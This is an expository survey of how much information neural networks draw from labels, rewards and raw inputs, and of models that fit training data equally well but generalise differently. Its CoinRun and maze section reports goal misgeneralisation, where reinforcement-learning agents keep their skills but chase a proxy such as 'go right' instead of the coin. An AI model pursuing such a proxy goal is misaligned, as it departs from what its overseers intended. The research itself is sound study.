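Language models provide a test without outside labels, since their targets come from the text itself. Belrose and colleagues proved that the frequencies of single tokens and of pairs of tokens correspond exactly to the means and covariances of the tokens written as vectors. They then tested Pythia, a family of language models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, on artificial text that had realistic frequencies but was otherwise random. Loss reached its first low point earlier on text with only realistic single-token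 frequencies than on text with realistic pair frequencies. Both low points came within the first few hundred training steps, and the losses then rose until about step 1,000.

The losses then fell again, unlike in the image classifiers. By then, the larger models had begun to infer the type of text from the earlier part of a passage, and their predictions improved as the passage went on. Different random initial weights had very little effect on this sequence. In the smallest models, the loss rose again late in training. Belrose and colleagues speculate that these models lack the capacity to keep the simple statistics while learning more complex ones.

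## How much of the learned information comes from labels

Networks trained on coarse or even random labels still learn a good deal about the structure of their inputs. Some researchers argue that they must, because labels contain far too little information to set all the weights of a large network.

Geoffrey Hinton made this argument about the brain in a 2014 Reddit question-and-answer session. The brain has about 10^14 synapses, the connections whose strengths change as we learn, but a human life lasts only about 10^9 seconds. The brain therefore has about 100,000 synapses to set for every second of life, and no teacher gives feedback that fast. Hinton concluded that people must do a lot of unsupervised learning, because only the senses supply enough data.

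Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, made a similar point at a conference in 2016, saying, "If intelligence is a cake, the bulk of the cake is unsupervised learning". He compared supervised learning to the icing and reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from rewards, to the cherry. Synced's *Yann LeCun Cake Analogy 2.0* (2019) reports his reasoning that the more information a machine has to predict about each example, the larger the machine can be. A human label contains little information, whereas predicting missing parts of the data can involve millions of bits per example. In 2019 LeCun changed "unsupervised" to "self-supervised" in the comparison. He conceded that the approach did not yet work well for predicting video.

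### Counting the bits

A label that picks one of k classes carries at most log2(k) bits. It carries less if some classes are more common, or if the learner can already guess the class from the image. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so each label carries at most 3.3 bits. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three 8-bit colour values per pixel, which makes 24,576 raw bits, about 7,400 times as many as the label. The table gives the same calculation for ImageNet, with images at the usual 224 × 224 pixels, and compares the labels with the number of weights in ResNet-18.

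| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Training pictures | 50,000 | 1.28 million |
| Classes | 10 | 1,000 |
| Raw bits per picture | 24,576 | 1.2 million |
| Bits per label, at most | 3.3 | 10 |
| Bits in all labels, at most | 166,000 | 12.8 million |
| Weights in ResNet-18 | 11 million | 12 million |
| Label bits per weight, at most | 0.015 | 1.1 |

These totals put an upper limit on how much information labels can contribute. If the images, initial weights and training order are fixed, the final weights depend only on the labels. There are 10^50,000 ways to label the CIFAR-10 training set, so training can produce at most that many final networks, and about 166,000 bits are enough to identify any one of them. ResNet-18 takes up more than 350 million bits at 32 bits per weight, so labels can account for less than one part in 2,000 of what is stored.

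Much of the rest comes from the random initial weights, which a computer can regenerate from a short seed, so not all of it is knowledge about pictures. Hinton also assumes that learning has to set each synapse separately. Artificial networks do not work that way, since even networks with random weights tend to compute simple functions, and a very wide network can fit its data while its weights hardly change. A learner with a suitable inductive bias needs only enough data to choose among functions, and that may take far fewer bits than the learner has weights.

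The main objection to counting the raw bits in the inputs is that most of them are noise. A picture made of random pixels also has 24,576 bits, but nothing in it helps to predict the next picture. In a photograph, the last few bits of each colour value depend largely on random variation in the camera's sensor. A count of raw bits therefore measures how much there is to predict, not how much of it is predictable. The same objection applies to LeCun's figure of millions of bits per example.

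### Labels and rewards

Reinforcement learning researchers objected to the cake analogy for a different reason. A group at DeepMind responded with a picture of a cake covered in cherries to argue that rewards can be plentiful. In 2017 Pieter Abbeel, a professor at Berkeley, added the example of Hindsight Experience Replay, a method that learns from failed attempts by treating whatever happened as the goal.

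The technology podcaster Dwarkesh Patel later wrote a post comparing supervised and reinforcement learning by their bits per sample. Some readers objected that he had compared the information in one correct answer with an average over right and wrong guesses, and he corrected part of the post. One reader worked through a fairer comparison. Suppose a model gives three possible next words probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. In supervised learning, the label identifies the correct word, which provides 1.49 bits on average. In reinforcement learning, the model picks a word according to these probabilities, and the reward shows only whether that word was correct. This gives 1 bit if the model picks the first word, 0.88 if it picks the second and 0.72 if it picks the third, or 0.91 bits on average.

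With two possible answers, the two methods are equally informative, because learning that one answer is wrong reveals the other. With 100,000 equally likely tokens, the correct token provides 16.6 bits, while a right-or-wrong reward for a single guess provides about 0.0002 bits. LeCun's ranking therefore holds by a wide margin for a model that rarely guesses right, but it may not hold when the feedback is richer. Another reader noted that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, received hundreds of bits per attempt by learning to imitate the choices of a stronger version of itself that had more time to search. Like the figures for labels, these are all upper limits, because a model may not retain all the information in its feedback.

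### What the weights absorb

*Prequential coding* measures how much a model learns during training. A sender and a receiver start with identical copies of an untrained language model. The sender transmits a text one token at a time, using the model's predictions as the code, so a token with probability p takes −log2(p) bits. After each token, both copies train on it in the same way, so they remain identical. By the end, the receiver has the whole text and the trained model. The total number of bits sent is the area under the loss curve.

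Part of that cost pays for the text itself, and one can estimate this part as the cost of sending the same text with the trained model. The remainder is the information in the weights:

information in the weights ≈ sum over all tokens of (loss before training on the token − loss of the final model on the token).

For example, if encoding four tokens takes 5, 3, 2 and 2 bits during training, and the final model would need 2 bits for each, the weights have absorbed 12 − 8 = 4 bits. The result is near zero for pure noise, because the loss never falls, and small for very simple text, because the loss falls at once and then stays flat.

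*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to the Pythia language models, using the checkpoint of each model that had been trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. The information in the weights grew roughly as the square root of the number of parameters. A model 100 times as large, trained on 100 times as much text, therefore learned only about ten times as much information.

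For a model with a billion parameters, the fitted curve gives a prequential estimate of about 19 billion bits, or roughly one bit per token of training text. That is about 1,500 times the total for ImageNet's labels, and none of it came from human labelling. But the estimate is loose, since storing the model's weights rounded to 4 bits each takes only 4 billion bits. If the trend continues, the prequential estimate will fall below the 4-bit figure at 20 to 30 billion parameters, which is larger than the largest Pythia model. Both figures are meant as upper limits, so they do not measure how much the model really knows.

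As with the guarantee based on P(f), a model with a shorter description has a tighter limit on its error. Finzi and colleagues derive a limit on the gap between training loss and expected loss, which gets tighter for larger models because information per token falls with scale. This limit applies to new tokens in contexts already in the training text, so it does not extend to unfamiliar kinds of text.

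### Separating structure from noise

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a measure that answers the objection about noise directly. They consider every program that can assign probabilities to a dataset X within a time limit T. Among these they look for the program P* that minimises

(length of P in bits) + (average number of bits needed to encode X using P).

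The first term, the length of P*, is the *epiplexity* of the data. It measures the structure that a learner with limited computing time can extract. The second term is the *time-bounded entropy*, which measures what still looks random to that learner.

A string of a million coin flips has almost no epiplexity, because a very short program ("every bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1") describes it as well as any other program could. Its time-bounded entropy is a million bits. For a string that alternates 0101..., both numbers are tiny. The time limit matters for data such as the output of a good pseudorandom number generator. A short program produced that output, so its Kolmogorov complexity is low. But no fast program can predict it without the seed, so a learner with limited time can't distinguish it from noise.

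Nobody can search through all programs, so researchers estimate epiplexity from neural networks. The simplest estimate is the area under the loss curve, as in the Pythia study. A more rigorous estimate comes from training a second network on data generated by the first and adding up how far apart their predictions are at each step. The simpler estimate is usually several times larger, but the two mostly rank datasets in the same order.

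An experiment with cellular automata shows that datasets of the same size can contain very different amounts of structure. A cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that changes step by step according to a fixed rule about neighbouring cells. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict the state of a row of 64 cells after 48 steps. The datasets for three rules were equally large and came from almost identical programs. Under rule 15, the models learned to predict the result almost immediately, so both epiplexity and entropy were low. Under rule 30, they made no progress, so the data had high entropy and almost no epiplexity. Under rule 54, the loss kept falling slowly, and epiplexity was high.

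They then compared English web text, records of chess games and CIFAR-5M, a large set of small pictures similar to those in CIFAR-10. Epiplexity was a tiny share of the total information in all three. Text had the most epiplexity and the pictures had the least, even though the pictures had the most total information. More than 99% of the information in the pictures was random, at least for models of up to 160 million parameters. Text also had the most epiplexity in estimates for much larger datasets and models, which were based on published loss curves.

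These results considerably weaken the comparison between labels and raw pictures. If at most 1% of the bits in CIFAR-10's pictures represent structure, the ratio of 7,400 to 1 shrinks to at most 74 to 1, and the true figure could be much lower. For labels, Finzi and his co-workers define a conditional epiplexity, the length of the best program for predicting labels from pictures. They do not report this length for CIFAR-10, but it cannot be much more than 166,000 bits, because a very short program can guess all ten classes with equal probability. So the inputs may well contain more learnable structure than the labels, but the size of the difference is unknown.

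A dataset with more epiplexity may also prepare a model better for some new tasks. In one test, researchers trained models on the same chess games written in two ways. One gave the moves and then the final position, which can be found simply by tracking the pieces. The other gave the final position first, so the model had to work out how the game could have led there. The second order was harder to predict and had higher epiplexity. After fine-tuning, models trained on either order did about equally well at chess puzzles, but those trained on the harder order were clearly better at judging which side was ahead, a task less similar to their training.

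The other evidence is an earlier experiment in which Jiang and colleagues chose training text for a language model with 1.3 billion parameters by favouring sources on which the loss was falling fastest. Compared with ordinary sampling, this method improved results on a set of seven tasks and on two unfamiliar collections of text, and the estimated epiplexity was also higher.

Both results are correlations, and Finzi and colleagues stress that high epiplexity does not guarantee success on a particular task, since the learned structure may be irrelevant to it. A better model can also extract less structure by this measure. In another experiment with rule 54, models with small computing budgets learned increasingly elaborate regularities as the budget grew. Past a certain budget, a network that could apply the rule step by step did better, and epiplexity dropped abruptly, probably because this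 network had found the short, exact rule.

### Information that applies to new examples

A network can also absorb information that is useless on new examples, as when it memorises random labels. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, adapt prequential coding to exclude this. Their sender and receiver both have the inputs, so the sender transmits only the labels. For n labelled examples, the *excess description length* (EDL) is

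EDL = (total loss on the n labels, each measured before the model trains on it) − n × (final model's average loss on test data).

Suppose transmitting 1,000 labels takes 1,500 bits, and the trained model needs 0.5 bits per label on test data. The EDL is 1,500 − 500 = 1,000 bits. The calculation uses test loss instead of training loss so that memorised labels don't count as learned information.

With random labels from k classes, encoding each label takes about log2(k) bits both during training and at test time, so the EDL is zero. This assumes that the model still treats all classes as equally likely on new inputs. A network that has memorised random labels often makes confident wrong predictions instead, which raises its test loss and makes the EDL negative. Donoway and colleagues interpret negative values as a sign that training has made generalisation worse.

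The main question is whether fine-tuning teaches a model a new skill or brings out one it already has. A language model asked "What is 2 + 2?" might answer "4", "2 × 2" or "a simple addition problem". It can already produce all three, and one example may be enough to show it which kind of answer to give. Teaching arithmetic to a model that has never learned it would take many more examples.

Early results are also available from a companion study of models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. The study tested fine-tuning methods that change only a small set of weights, and measured how much information those weights can absorb before the results fall behind those of ordinary fine-tuning. The limit was about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trainable weight for skills the model already had, and more than 1 bit for new skills. Teaching a model multiplication in a different notation beforehand lowered the limit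 by a factor of 10 to 100. The same labels can therefore have different roles, depending on what the model learned earlier.

Their claim that a label can provide more information about the correct rule than the label's own entropy is true for a single surprising label, but not on average. Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely rules, and only one of them gives the answer "yes" to a certain question. A "yes" identifies the rule and so provides 10 bits, but it comes up only once in 1,024 times, so the expected information is about 0.01 bits. A yes-or-no label provides at most 1 bit on average. The argument about existing skills does not depend on this claim, because a model with only a few candidate skills needs only a few bits to choose between them.

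### How small a fine-tuning update can be

Fine-tuning experiments support the idea that choosing among existing abilities takes little information. In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020), Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta trained only a short list of numbers z and computed all the weights from it:

weights = pretrained weights + Mz,

where M is a fixed random matrix. With just 200 numbers in z, RoBERTa, a language model with hundreds of millions of weights, reached 90% of its usual fine-tuned performance at recognising whether two sentences mean the same thing.

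An update made of few numbers can still hold many bits. At 32 bits each, 200 numbers could hold 6,400 bits, while the roughly 3,700 yes-or-no labels in that training set contain at most 3,700 bits. To find out how much information an update needs, one has to compress it and check whether the model still behaves as before.

David, Caillon and Allauzen (2026), in *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning*, do this for LoRA, a widely used method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, called an adapter. They compress a trained adapter to various sizes, load it back into the model and measure the loss on held-out data. If L_0 is the loss without the adapter, L_full the loss with the uncompressed adapter and L_r the loss with a version compressed to r bits per value, then

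retained gain = (L_0 − L_r) / (L_0 − L_full).

The *behavioural rate* is the smallest number of bits per value that retains 90% of the gain. It was 0.41 for an adapter trained on mathematics problems with Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with about 7 billion parameters. At that rate the adapter takes up about 2 megabytes, compared with about 15 gigabytes for the model. Mirzaei and colleagues had already shown in 2025 that adapters still work when compressed to very low precision. When David's team tested Mirzaei and colleagues' method on another model, it kept 95% of the gain at about 1.6 bits per value.

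The amount of information in the training data does not determine how many bits the update needs. David and colleagues tested this with datasets whose information content they knew exactly. They taught a model 128 associations, each between a pair of names and one of 16 labels. A random choice among 16 labels contains 4 bits. Depending on the rule that generated the labels, the whole set contained from 4 bits (a single random choice) to 512 bits (128 independent choices). A version of prequential coding ranked the datasets correctly by information content, with estimates 1.1 to 3.5 times the true values. The behavioural rates did not follow the same order.

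The rate depends on the model as well as the data. When the researchers fine-tuned seven models on the same three datasets, one dataset had the lowest rate for six of the models but not for the seventh. The mathematics adapter needed 0.41 bits per value with Qwen2.5-7B and 1.03 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a closely related model specialised in mathematics. Within one model and one type of data, the rate tended to rise with the number of different training examples. A better compression method could lower all these rates.

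Which parts of the update were preserved also mattered more than the number of bits. At about 1 bit per value, one compression method kept 86% of the gain and another kept only 3%, even though the second reproduced the adapter's weights slightly more accurately. The second method had saved space by deleting small but important parts of the adapter.

In another experiment, David's team paired each mathematics problem with the worked solution to a different problem, followed by the correct final answer. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on these data lowered its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 77.6% to 23.7%. Compressing the adapter raised accuracy to 82.9%, above that of the original model, and even a version of about 0.4 megabytes reached 81.4%. Much of the improvement came from reducing the magnitude of the update, which suggests that the adapter had changed the model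 in a partly useful direction, but by too much. The mismatched solutions probably taught the model little mathematics, so the useful part of the update more likely helped it apply what it already knew.

### Few bits with large effects

The claim that labels supply few bits is well supported for ordinary image classification, where the number of classes and examples sets a strict limit. The labels still matter a lot, since networks trained on the same pictures with random labels do no better than chance on new pictures.

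Labels can supply only a small part of the information a network learns and still determine whether the network is useful. Suppose a network has learned from its inputs to sort pictures into ten clean clusters, much as the networks trained by Yang and colleagues on coarse labels did. There are 10! = 3,628,800 ways to assign ten class names to ten clusters, so choosing the right one takes about 22 bits. Nearly every answer is right with the correct assignment and wrong if every name is attached to the wrong cluster, even though the network has learned exactly as much about the pictures in both cases.

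Labels also influence which structure a network learns. In the experiments by Hong and colleagues, each photograph's label carried at most 5.2 bits when there were 38 possible labels, and at most 14.4 bits when there were 21,843. The extra nine bits are a negligible fraction of the raw information in a photograph, but the network trained with them learned a much more useful representation. Fine-tuning a language model on a small dataset can also change its behaviour on a wide range of unrelated questions.

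Average measures can hide such effects. Donoway and colleagues point out that a rule saving Δ bits on a fraction π of inputs improves the average loss by only π × Δ. For example, a rule that saves 5 bits on one input in 10,000 improves the average by 0.0005 bits, which is too little to notice in most tests, even though the rule may completely determine the answer for those inputs.

More labels do not always help to select the right structure. Imagine a network that has learned 1,000 features from its inputs, any of which could determine its output. In principle, about ten bits are enough to pick one, and ten well-chosen yes-or-no labels could provide them. But if two features agree on every training example, even 50,000 labels provide no information about which one the network should use.

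## Models that fit equally well and behave differently on unfamiliar inputs

When several features fit the training labels equally well, researchers find out which one a network uses by building inputs for which those features predict different labels. They first check that the models they are comparing do about equally well on ordinary held-out data. Differences on the new inputs then reflect how each model generalizes where the training data don't determine the answer, not how well it learned the task.

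Repeating the same training many times shows how much a model's behavior on unfamiliar inputs depends on chance factors, such as the random initial weights. If every run produces a model that relies on the same feature, the cause is probably something the runs share, such as the architecture or the data.

### One hundred copies of the same model

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, 100 times on the same sentence pairs. The task was to decide whether the second sentence in each pair follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. All runs started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the examples and the initial weights of a small classifier added on top.

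Some models are trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In the training data, a second sentence that reuses the words of the first usually follows from it, so a model can do well by checking for shared words. That shortcut fails on a test set called HANS, which contains pairs such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". A model that only checks for shared words is always wrong on pairs like this, while random guessing is right half the time.

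All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary held-out pairs. On pairs that swapped subject and object, they scored between 0% and 66%, with an average of 19%. The range was wider, from 4% to 76%, when the first sentence contained a phrase such as "behind the manager". But all the models made the same mistake on passive sentences, inferring "The student stopped the doctor" from "The student was stopped by the doctor", and none scored above 4%. Chance therefore had a large effect on some constructions and almost none on others.

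According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues found in 2022 that the better models and those that rely on shared words lie in separate regions of low loss. The models thus seem to fall into distinct groups.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment with a larger version of BERT. They also repeated the pretraining five times and fine-tuned each resulting model 20 times. Scores on HANS again varied widely, depending on both the pretraining run and the fine-tuning run. The rank correlation between a model's score on HANS and its score on ordinary pairs was only 0.07, so picking the best model on the ordinary test would not have helped find one that did well on HANS.

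### Underspecification

D'Amour's team call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but differ in other ways. They distinguish this from cases in which the wrong feature helps a model predict the training labels. One skin-cancer classifier, for example, relied on the ink marks that surgeons draw around suspicious spots. The marks may carry information that the rest of the photograph lacks, in which case the most accurate model on such data has to use them, and every training run should end with the same fault. When a procedure is underspecified, an equally accurate model without the fault exists, but nothing in the procedure selects it.

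They tested this on two image classifiers, training 50 copies of ResNet-50 from scratch on ImageNet and fine-tuning 30 copies of BiT, a larger network, from one pretrained model. They then tested all the copies on distorted pictures and on ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets, and the share of pictures on which two copies gave different answers.

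| | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Accuracy on pixelated pictures | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Accuracy on pictures with altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Accuracy on ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |
| Disagreement between copies on ImageNet | 16.0% | 6.4% |
| Disagreement between copies on ObjectNet | 50.9% | 25.3% |

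The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated pictures as on ordinary ones. But average accuracy also fell from 76% to 20%, a drop far larger than the differences between copies. Most of the drop was common to all the copies, so underspecification explains only part of it.

The same happened with medical models. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten models to detect eye disease in photographs of the retina. Two of them gave similarly reliable confidence estimates for the four camera types in the training data, but their reliability clearly differed for a fifth type.

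D'Amour's team also tested how strongly the 100 BERT models linked professions to gender. The models rated how similar two sentences were, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.87 to 0.90 with human ratings. The team then used the models to compare sentences about a profession with the same sentences about "a man" or "a woman". The correlation between each model's gender associations and the share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. More accurate models did not show clearly stronger associations, so a model does not need strong ones to do the task well.

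Small differences between runs need more care because a finite test set adds noise. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes 1,000 fine-tuning runs for each of two sizes of BERT. For the smaller size, error rates on the test set had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points. The estimated standard deviation with unlimited test examples was only 0.21 points, so most of the variation was noise. For the larger size, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08 points, so most of the variation came from real differences between the trained models. Noise of this size cannot explain a range of 0% to 66%, but it could explain some of the smaller differences in other studies. For example, when D'Amour and colleagues tested a skin-condition classifier on four skin types, only one type showed more variation than noise would easily produce.

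BERT is old for a language model, but newer architectures still show the effect. Li and colleagues' parenthesis classifiers from 2025 and Yang and Park's city models from 2026 also scored similarly on familiar inputs and very differently on unfamiliar combinations. Those models were small too, and none of these experiments measured how much today's largest models vary between runs.

### Texture against shape

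In ordinary photographs, an object's shape and surface texture nearly always indicate the same category. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) combined the shape of one object with the texture of another using style transfer, a method that repaints one picture with the texture of a second. One of their 1,280 test pictures has the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. They showed the pictures to people and to four convolutional networks, all of which correctly recognised the original objects and textures.

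Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time and ResNet-50 did so 22.1% of the time. The other three networks ranged from 17.2% to 42.9%. All four networks leaned towards texture, but to different degrees.

The architecture does not force this preference. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures chose the shape 81% of the time. On ordinary photographs, the correct label was among its top five guesses 82.6% of the time. For a network trained on ordinary photographs and tested on the repainted ones, the figure was 16.4%.

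The original ImageNet training set allowed a solution based on small local patterns, with little information about shape. Another network, limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels, had the right label among its top five guesses for 70% of ordinary photographs. A network with the same restriction reached only 10% on repainted pictures.

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) disputes the interpretation of the cat-and-elephant test. Style transfer covers the background as well as the object, so it gives the network more texture than shape. The transferred textures also contain some shape, such as parts of outlines. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

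One study removed one kind of information from pictures at a time and measured how much of its accuracy each model kept. Smoothing a picture reduced its texture. Cutting it into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffling the pieces disrupted the overall shape, and a 6 by 6 grid also disrupted local shapes such as an ear or a wheel. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when texture was reduced and 83% when the overall shape was disrupted, but only 28% when local shapes were disrupted too. In that last condition, people kept 76%, a ResNet-50 with a modern training recipe kept 62%, and ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network, kept 65%.

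Burgert and colleagues' comparison between texture and shape is slightly uneven. By their own measures, smoothing left about half of the texture, while the finer shuffling left less than a fifth of the shape. The networks may therefore seem indifferent to texture partly because the texture test was milder. The tests also differ in what they measure, since pictures with conflicting cues show which cue a network follows when both are present, while removing a cue shows whether the network needs it. Both studies found that older networks depended more than people do on small local patterns, and that different training can greatly reduce this dependence.

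### One simple feature among many

It is hard to say whether texture is simpler than shape, because there is no agreed way to measure the simplicity of either. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, avoided this problem by designing their own features. Each input was a list of numbers, any one of which was enough to predict the label. They measured a feature's complexity by how many straight pieces the boundary between the classes needs. For the simplest number, a single threshold separated the two classes. For the others, the classes alternated in five or seven bands.

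Replacing one feature's values with values from randomly chosen other examples tests whether a trained network used that feature. Doing this to the simplest feature reduced accuracy to 50%, the level of guessing. Doing it to all the complex features at once hardly changed the outputs. The result was the same with 249 complex features and one simple one. But networks trained without the simple feature learned the complex features perfectly from the same number of examples.

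The same happened with pictures that each had a handwritten digit above a photograph, with a zero always above a car and a one always above a truck. Four standard image networks trained on these pictures used only the digit. Replacing the photograph had no effect, although one of them could distinguish the cars from the trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

The networks preferred the simple feature even when it was less reliable than the complex ones. Shah and colleagues added noise to the simple feature so that it predicted only 95% of labels, while each complex feature still predicted all of them. The networks still made no use of the complex features. They fitted at least 98% of the training labels, apparently by memorising many of the examples that the simple feature got wrong, but scored about 95% on test data. Here the simplicity bias reduced accuracy even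 on inputs from the same source as the training set.

These features are much more cleanly separated than those in ordinary data. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) say in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that researchers use such partly artificial datasets because there is no general definition of a feature. They propose a rigorous definition of simplicity bias, but only for networks with one hidden layer. The experiments with designed features therefore show that networks can ignore every feature except the simplest, but not how often this happens with natural data.

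### Paying for a more complex rule

If networks always used the simplest available feature, more training data would not change their choice. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, argue that it does, because a complex rule becomes worthwhile once there are enough examples. They compare training to compressing the labels and, as in the definition of epiplexity, count the bits for the rule as well as those for the data. For N examples, the expected total is

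total bits = (bits to describe the rule) + N × (average bits per label when using the rule).

The account predicts that a network will use whichever rule gives the lowest total. Suppose a simple rule takes L_1 bits to describe and leaves a cost of c_1 bits per label, while a complex rule takes L_2 bits and leaves c_2. The complex rule becomes cheaper when

N > (L_2 − L_1) / (c_1 − c_2).

For example, a rule that recognises water birds from the background might take 100 bits to describe and leave 0.8 bits per label to encode. A rule based on the bird itself might take 1,000 bits and leave 0.2 bits per label. The two totals are equal at 900 / 0.6 = 1,500 examples. With fewer examples, the background rule gives the shorter total description, although it fails for a water bird on land.

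More data can also favor a less reliable rule. Suppose a third rule uses details of the particular locations in the training set, takes 4,600 bits to describe and leaves 0.1 bits per label. It gives the shortest total description after 3,600 / 0.1 = 36,000 examples, but it may fail at any new location. Between 1,500 and 36,000 examples, the rule based on the bird itself compresses best, so simplicity bias keeps the model from learning the more complex, unreliable rule.

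Marty and colleagues tested the idea by training networks to classify coloured handwritten digits as below 5 or at least 5. In one experiment, the digit always determined the label, and its colour matched the label in 75% of cases. Using colour alone leaves about 0.81 bits of uncertainty per label. Networks relied on colour when trained on few examples and on the digit when trained on more.

In the other experiment, the researchers flipped 15% of the labels, so even a perfect reading of the digit left about 0.61 bits of uncertainty per label. Colour had no overall connection with the label, but a pattern in the last column of pixels determined which label each colour indicated. A network that memorised 100 such patterns could combine them with colour to predict every label. Networks relied on the digit when they had an intermediate amount of data and switched to the patterns when they had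 more.

To predict the switching points, the researchers estimated the description length of each rule. They trained networks on versions of the data in which only one feature carried information and calculated the length by prequential coding, so a rule counts as simple if a network needs few examples to learn it. They then varied how reliable the features were and how many patterns there were to memorise, and compared the predictions with the points at which trained networks changed their main feature. The correlation between predicted and actual points was 0.976.

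The prediction is not fully independent of the behaviour it predicts, because the description lengths come from the same kind of network. The result shows that measurements on separate features can together predict which feature a network will use when they occur together, but not that networks favour the feature with the shorter program in some neutral language. The networks were also small, with two hidden layers of 256 units, and they changed features gradually, whereas the theory predicts a sudden switch.

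The account easily explains some of Shah and colleagues' results. If the simplest feature predicts every label, adding a complex feature makes the rule longer to describe without shortening the encoding of the labels, however much data there is. The noisy case is harder to explain. The simple feature was uninformative for only a tenth of the examples, so a complex rule would save 0.1 bits per label on average. It would shorten the total description only if the training set had more than ten examples for each extra bit needed to describe the rule. Shah and colleagues' training sets may have been too small for that, or gradient descent may be worse than an ideal compressor at balancing the length of the rule against the bits it saves. Marty and colleagues did not test those datasets.

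### The coin at the end of the level

The same ambiguity arises when an agent learns from rewards instead of labels. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and must reach a coin. The coin gave the only reward, and during training it was always at the right-hand end, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward.

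When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. They call this *goal misgeneralisation*, which means that the agent keeps its skills in a new setting but appears to pursue a goal other than the one the reward specified. The reward was correct throughout, so a better reward function would not have prevented it.

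The coin often lies on the agent's path, so the results have to be compared with how often an agent would collect it by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a later experiment in which a standard agent collected the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. This small difference may only mean that the standard agent was better at staying alive.

"Go right" is only one interpretation of the agent's behaviour. The agent might instead have learned to approach the wall at the end. To check, Langosco's team built levels in which the character could pass through that wall. The agent reached the wall 114 times and carried on to the right every time. But the part of the agent that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall. It had learned a different substitute for the coin from the part that chooses actions, even though the two were trained together.

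Moving the coin in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and moving it in more levels reduced it further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which the coin appeared anywhere in the last fifth of each training level. The agent then went for coins throughout the level, including in places where it had never seen one.

The few changed levels rule out "go right" but are consistent with many other rules. For example, an agent could have learned to go right except in levels that looked like the changed ones. It learned to go for the coin instead, which suggests that this rule was easier for the network to learn than a list of exceptions. This result is informative about inductive bias because counting the rules that fit would not have predicted it.

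The remedy works better in some environments than in others. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner, and it learned to go to the corner. When they instead trained it with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner, the agent still relied on location unless the region was quite large. In another maze, the reward was a yellow line in every training level. When the agent later had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time. Colour and shape had predicted the reward equally well in training, so the preference for colour came from the agent's bias.

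### Inputs that a network treats as identical

All these experiments begin with a guess about which features matter, such as texture or the position of a coin. In 2023 Feather and colleagues searched for networks' blind spots without such a guess. They recorded the activity that a natural picture or sound produced in one layer of a network, then started from noise and adjusted it until the activity in that layer matched. They called the result a *model metamer*, after the term for physically different colours that look the same to people.

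If the match is exact, every later layer receives the same numbers for both inputs, so the network must give them the same answer. Feather and colleagues also asked people to identify the metamers. People often could not recognise those made from late layers at all, whether the network was trained with or without labels. Some changes to the networks made their metamers easier to recognise, but the networks still differed clearly from people.

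They also showed each network's metamers to other networks. The better other networks recognised them, the better people tended to recognise them too. A network therefore discards some information that other networks trained for the same task retain, so the task cannot require discarding it. Metamers are deliberately unusual inputs, however. They show that a network can respond in much the same way to two very different inputs, but not how often such inputs occur in ordinary use.

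### Errors that models share

Separately trained models still agree far more often than they would if their errors were independent. McCoy and colleagues found that two of their BERT models gave the same answer on ordinary sentence pairs 93.1% of the time. With three possible answers and 84% accuracy, models with independent errors would agree only about 72% of the time. All 100 models were wrong on the same 526 of the 9,815 pairs.

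Some of those 526 pairs arguably have the wrong label, so the models may have been right about them. Others require counting or knowledge of the world. The models also shared their pretrained weights, so their agreement is less surprising.

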